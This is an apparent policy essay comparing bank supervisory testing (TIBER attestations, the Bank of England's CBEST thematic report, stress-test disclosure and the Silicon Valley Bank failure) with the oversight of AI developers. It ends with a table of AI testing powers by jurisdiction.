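At the end, the authority signs an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation lists the dates, the functions in scope, any of these that went untested, how long the attack lasted and the documents the authority examined. It contains no findings or grade. A bank where the testers captured every flag would receive the same kind of attestation as a bank where they captured none.

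The document confirming that a bank completed the test deliberately gives no grade, since the ECB describes the test as a learning exercise that nobody passes or fails. Leaving out a grade also removes one reason for a bank to prefer gentle testers. But a customer could easily mistake the document for proof of security, and the same would happen if AI developers advertised that they had completed an official red-team test.

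A test manager can declare a test invalid if someone cheats or if the secrecy, safety or quality of the test is compromised. The bank may continue the test to learn from it, but won't get an attestation.

The attestation is most useful in other countries. According to DORA's text, reproduced in Cyberday's *Article 26*, its purpose is to let authorities recognise each other's tests. If a French bank also runs critical services in Germany and Italy, the authority in charge tells its German and Italian counterparts about the planned test. They then have 20 working days to ask to observe it or to assign their own test manager. Observers receive the scope, the summary, the repair plan and the attestation. Under the ECB's framework, an authority that took no part can still receive all of these except the scope, by agreement.

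The attestation confirms to a foreign authority that the test was sound, and the summary describes the findings. The authority needs both because a sound test may have found serious problems. The arrangement also depends on common rules, and a centre at the ECB checks that each country's version of TIBER is compatible with the others.

The EU, New York and Illinois will all oversee the same few AI developers, so their regulators could save a lot of work by relying on the same attestations. But an attestation has to certify that a test met some standard, and governments have not yet agreed on one for red-team attacks on AI safeguards.

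### What the Bank of England publishes

The UK has a similar programme called CBEST, which the Bank of England runs with two other financial regulators. It also publishes a yearly report on the weaknesses that the tests found, without naming any firm. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets' infrastructure. It groups the weaknesses into five areas:

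- Systems and data: inconsistent settings, missing software updates and weak encryption of stored data.
- Identity and access: weak passwords, passwords stored as plain text, and accounts with more privileges than they need.
- Detection: badly tuned monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack or the theft of data.
- Networks: too little separation between critical systems and the rest.
- Staff: employees who fell for phishing or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that didn't properly check who was calling.

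Most of these faults are basic. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that banks already have access to public lists of known software flaws, yet the testers still found unpatched systems. Other firms can act on this without knowing which banks failed.

The report doesn't show whether security is improving. It omits how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, how long the testers took and how often the defenders caught them. It counts 469 successful "tactics", or about 36 per assessment, but not the attempts that failed. If next year's total were 300, the defences might be stronger, or the testers might have found a short route and stopped looking for others. This was also the first report to classify the attackers' methods using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, so there is no earlier breakdown to compare it with.

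The only scores in the report are the firms' ratings of their own use of threat intelligence, which were above target in all four areas the questionnaire covers. I would give these ratings little weight, because governments tend to score their own health preparedness higher than outside experts do.

The Bank of England could easily publish the number of firms with each weakness, but 13 firms are too few for a reliable yearly trend. Suppose nine of 13 had weak passwords one year and six of a different 13 the next. Even if nothing had changed, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 43% of the time. Regulators can measure change more reliably by comparing a firm's results with those of its previous test, but the two tests may have had different testers, because the Bank strongly encourages firms to switch testing companies each time. New testers are more likely to notice what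 the last ones missed, but they make the two results harder to compare.

### Why banks' stress tests are public

Supervisors treat stress tests differently. These tests estimate how much capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, a bank would have left after an imagined recession. The Bank of England names the banks in its published results, and its *Financial Stability Report December 2025* (2025) has a chapter on the latest test. Publishing a bad capital ratio doesn't help hackers break into a bank, but depositors and lenders may panic.

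In May 2009, during a financial crisis, American supervisors took the risk of publishing stress-test results for the 19 largest bank holding companies. They estimated that together these companies could lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession deepened. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and the supervisors published the amount for each. Bank of America had the largest gap, at $33.9 billion.

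The results helped calm investors, although it's hard to separate their effect from that of the government's other rescue measures. The Treasury had promised to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it elsewhere. By November, nine of the ten banks had met their capital targets, and the tenth, the car-finance company GMAC, turned to the Treasury.

*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) examined how bank share prices reacted to stress test results. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares did worse at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected, which is good evidence for publishing amounts and not just a pass or fail. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) found that later American tests also moved prices and trading,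 and found no sign that investors had stopped doing their own research.

A published test can falsely reassure people. The Belgian-French bank Dexia comfortably passed the European stress test in July 2011, but governments had to rescue it that October. The test hadn't included a default by a European government, and Dexia held a lot of government debt.

Banks may also learn to tailor their behavior to the test. *An Examination of Bank Behavior Around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when a test began, but that the improvement later reversed. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test. A bank learns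 less from a test when it can predict its result, and it can prepare for the test more easily.

The Federal Reserve long kept parts of its stress-test models secret for this reason. Banks complained that they couldn't challenge errors in a model they couldn't see, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models. Michael Barr, one of its governors, objected that this would weaken the test. Both sides have a point, but keeping a method secret is easier to defend when an independent expert can inspect it. For AI, the equivalent would be to publish each developer's results, keep the questions secret from the developers, and have an outside reviewer check the quality of the questions.

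### When supervisors keep a weakness to themselves

A serious drawback of supervisory secrecy is that outsiders can't see when a supervisor knows about a problem and does too little. The best-documented example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion.

The Federal Reserve published its own review that April, along with many of the confidential documents. In 2021, its examiners had found basic weaknesses in how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits. In the summer of 2022, they lowered the bank's management rating. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The review, which Barr led, concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the problems and had not acted forcefully enough on those they did identify.

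American law bars banks from disclosing their supervisory ratings and findings, so depositors and journalists couldn't ask why so many findings were still unresolved. The Federal Reserve publishes figures on unresolved findings for groups of banks, but a group total doesn't show when one bank has three times as many as the others.

Secrecy was only part of the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. Its public accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds at the end of 2022, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity, and most depositors paid no attention until March 2023. The bank also wasn't due to take the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024. The test might not have helped, because its main scenario at the time had interest rates falling, and rising rates had caused the bank's losses.

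The usual defence of secrecy is that publishing the findings could have started the run earlier. That argument is stronger for banks than for AI developers, because fleeing depositors can destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered. A developer that loses customers over poor safeguards loses revenue, but its models don't become more dangerous. An AI regulator could therefore name any developer with serious findings well past their repair date, and publish the number of those findings, without describing the weaknesses.

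### What AI oversight has and lacks

Confidential testing of banks works mainly because the law requires it. A bank can't withdraw when a result looks bad, and an official can reject the bank's choice of scope or testers. Qualified testers and an official who follows the whole test make the results credible. The number of firms matters less for the test itself, but having many helps a regulator publish common weaknesses without revealing which firms have them. This is hard with only a handful of AI developers.

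No major jurisdiction has all of this for AI:

| Jurisdiction | Can an authority require a test? | Who does the testing? | What do officials see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, since August 2026 | Developers, outside evaluators, and the AI Office or experts it appoints | Full reports on each model, and more on request |
| UK | No | The AI Security Institute's staff | What developers agree to show |
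| US, federal | No, unless Congress acts | Developers, and evaluators they invite | What developers agree to show |
| California | No | Developers, and evaluators they choose | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
| China | Yes, for many public services | Developers or firms they hire | Security assessments before launch |

The EU is closest to the banking model. It has the legal powers, but no regular cycle of attacks on developers' live systems and no minimum qualifications for testers as precise as those in DORA. The UK has some of the most experienced testers but no general power to require developers to admit them. In the US, the Illinois audits will fill part of the gap, and the FRONTIER Act would fill more if it passed. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for public generative AI services that could influence opinion, but these focus mainly on forbidden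 content, and the regulator publishes lists of registered services without the assessment results.

Even with the right powers, an AI regulator shouldn't copy the timetable for every model, because a test that takes more than a year would be too slow for models that developers replace every few months. Such a test would suit safeguards that change more slowly, such as the protection of model weights and the monitoring of AI agents that staff use internally. Regulators could test those every year or two and use quicker, automated tests for each new model.
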